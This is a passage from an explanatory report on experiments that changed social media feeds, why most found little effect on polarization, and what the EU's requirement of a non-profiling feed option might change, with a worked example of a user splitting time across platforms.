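The Meta researchers suggested that three months might be too short. But the shortest experiment on a real feed found one of the clearest effects, and two three-month experiments found none, so duration can't be the main reason their results differ. All the experiments could still have been too short. If a feed shapes opinion over ten years, people who have had it for that long may need years to change back. The six-month experiment is weak evidence against a slow build-up, since its effect was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. Stray and colleagues believe they measured a settled effect, because users seem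 to finish adjusting to a new algorithm in about three months. But that is how long people take to adjust their use of a platform, and their attitudes may take longer to change.

The connections people already had explain the chronological feed's null result well. Facebook and Instagram users had collected friends, groups and pages for years, partly from the platform's suggestions, and still saw their posts when the ranking stopped. But this can't explain why Nyhan and colleagues found no effect, because they moved down posts from those same friends, groups and pages. The small share of political content on Facebook and the influence of other sources are more plausible explanations for that result.

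Another possible explanation is that the researchers asked about attitudes that rarely change. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party allegiance and affective polarization are too rigid to change in a few weeks, whereas people are still making up their minds about a new criminal case or a war. Their results fit this explanation, as do those on migration news, which changed opinions but not feelings. But hostile posts changed feelings within a week. The effect may depend on what the feed contains, with news changing people's views of the events it covers and insults changing their views of the people insulted. If so, an experiment would find no effect if it changed one kind of content but measured the views that the other kind affects.

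Ludwig and colleagues add that a chronological feed changes too many things at once. For example, they say it brought in more hateful and untrustworthy content, which could have cancelled the benefit of less political filtering. The claim about hateful content is doubtful, because uncivil content on Facebook fell, but the general point is sound. If less incivility makes people friendlier and more untrustworthy content makes them angrier, the average effect can be zero although both effects are real. Participants with the chronological feed also still saw posts by friends whose own feeds were ranked, so the experiment only partly removed the algorithm's influence on them.

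Changing a feed may simply have a small effect on affective polarization, of about the same size in many of these studies, rather than the large hidden effect that all these explanations assume. Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 standard deviations, leaving Instagram by 0.030 and the five alternative rankings by 0.027. Stray and colleagues put the effect of opposing news in Levy's Facebook experiment at 0.03. Researchers reported the two results on leaving a platform as null and the other two as successes, mostly because of sample sizes and corrections for multiple tests. Still, an effect of 1.5 points equals about two and a half years of the long-run rise in American affective polarization, which has averaged 0.6 points a year.

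The evidence on opinion polarization is more limited. Few of the experiments on real feeds measured it, and the clearest effect, on X, shifted people's opinions in one direction rather than moving two groups further apart.

### What a feed without profiling would change

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires one of these interventions. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, must offer at least one recommender option that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning building a picture of a person from their data. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) treats a chronological feed as the obvious example, though a feed ranked by overall popularity could also qualify.

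Offering a chronological feed only has an effect if users choose it. In the American sample of active X users, 24 percent were already using the chronological feed when the experiment began, and they were older and more likely to have a degree than the rest. If Europeans behave similarly, most will stay on the default.

The experiments suggest that switching to a chronological feed does little to change people's opinions. Most of what they see still comes from accounts they already follow. On Facebook, the balance between political allies and opponents stayed the same. On X, switching can even reduce contact with the other side. Conservative posts made up 5.4 percent of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds, compared with 9.3 percent in their ranked feeds.

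A larger effect might appear if everybody switched to a chronological feed. Pisani and colleagues fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, then simulated such a feed. In the simulation, users spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more in every month. An experiment that switches only scattered individuals can't detect this kind of change. But the simulation covers audience segregation on one platform, not opinions, and the model tends to show more segregation than the real data do. The gains also depend on everyone switching, which is unlikely if the choice is voluntary.

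For someone who uses several platforms, the clearest effect is on how they divide their time. Suppose Ines turns on the new option on her homophilic platform and, like the participants in the Meta study, spends a fifth less time there. Her twenty minutes become sixteen, and she spends the other four on the neutral platform. If the accounts she follows keep her share of allies at 90 percent, her opinion in the two-camp model would move from 0.79 to about 0.63. If everyone in both camps did the same, the camps would move from ±0.79 to about ±0.61. The split would easily survive, because people would still spend 27 percent of their time on the homophilic platform, and anything above about 15.5 percent keeps the split stable.

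If the platform's algorithm, rather than her list of follows, had been hiding opponents from Ines, the new feed would show her many more of them, and the split could end if enough people switched. If she spent the four minutes on another ranked feed full of angry posts, she might come to like the other camp less. The law gives her a choice on each large platform separately, so she would have to make it several times to change most of what she sees.
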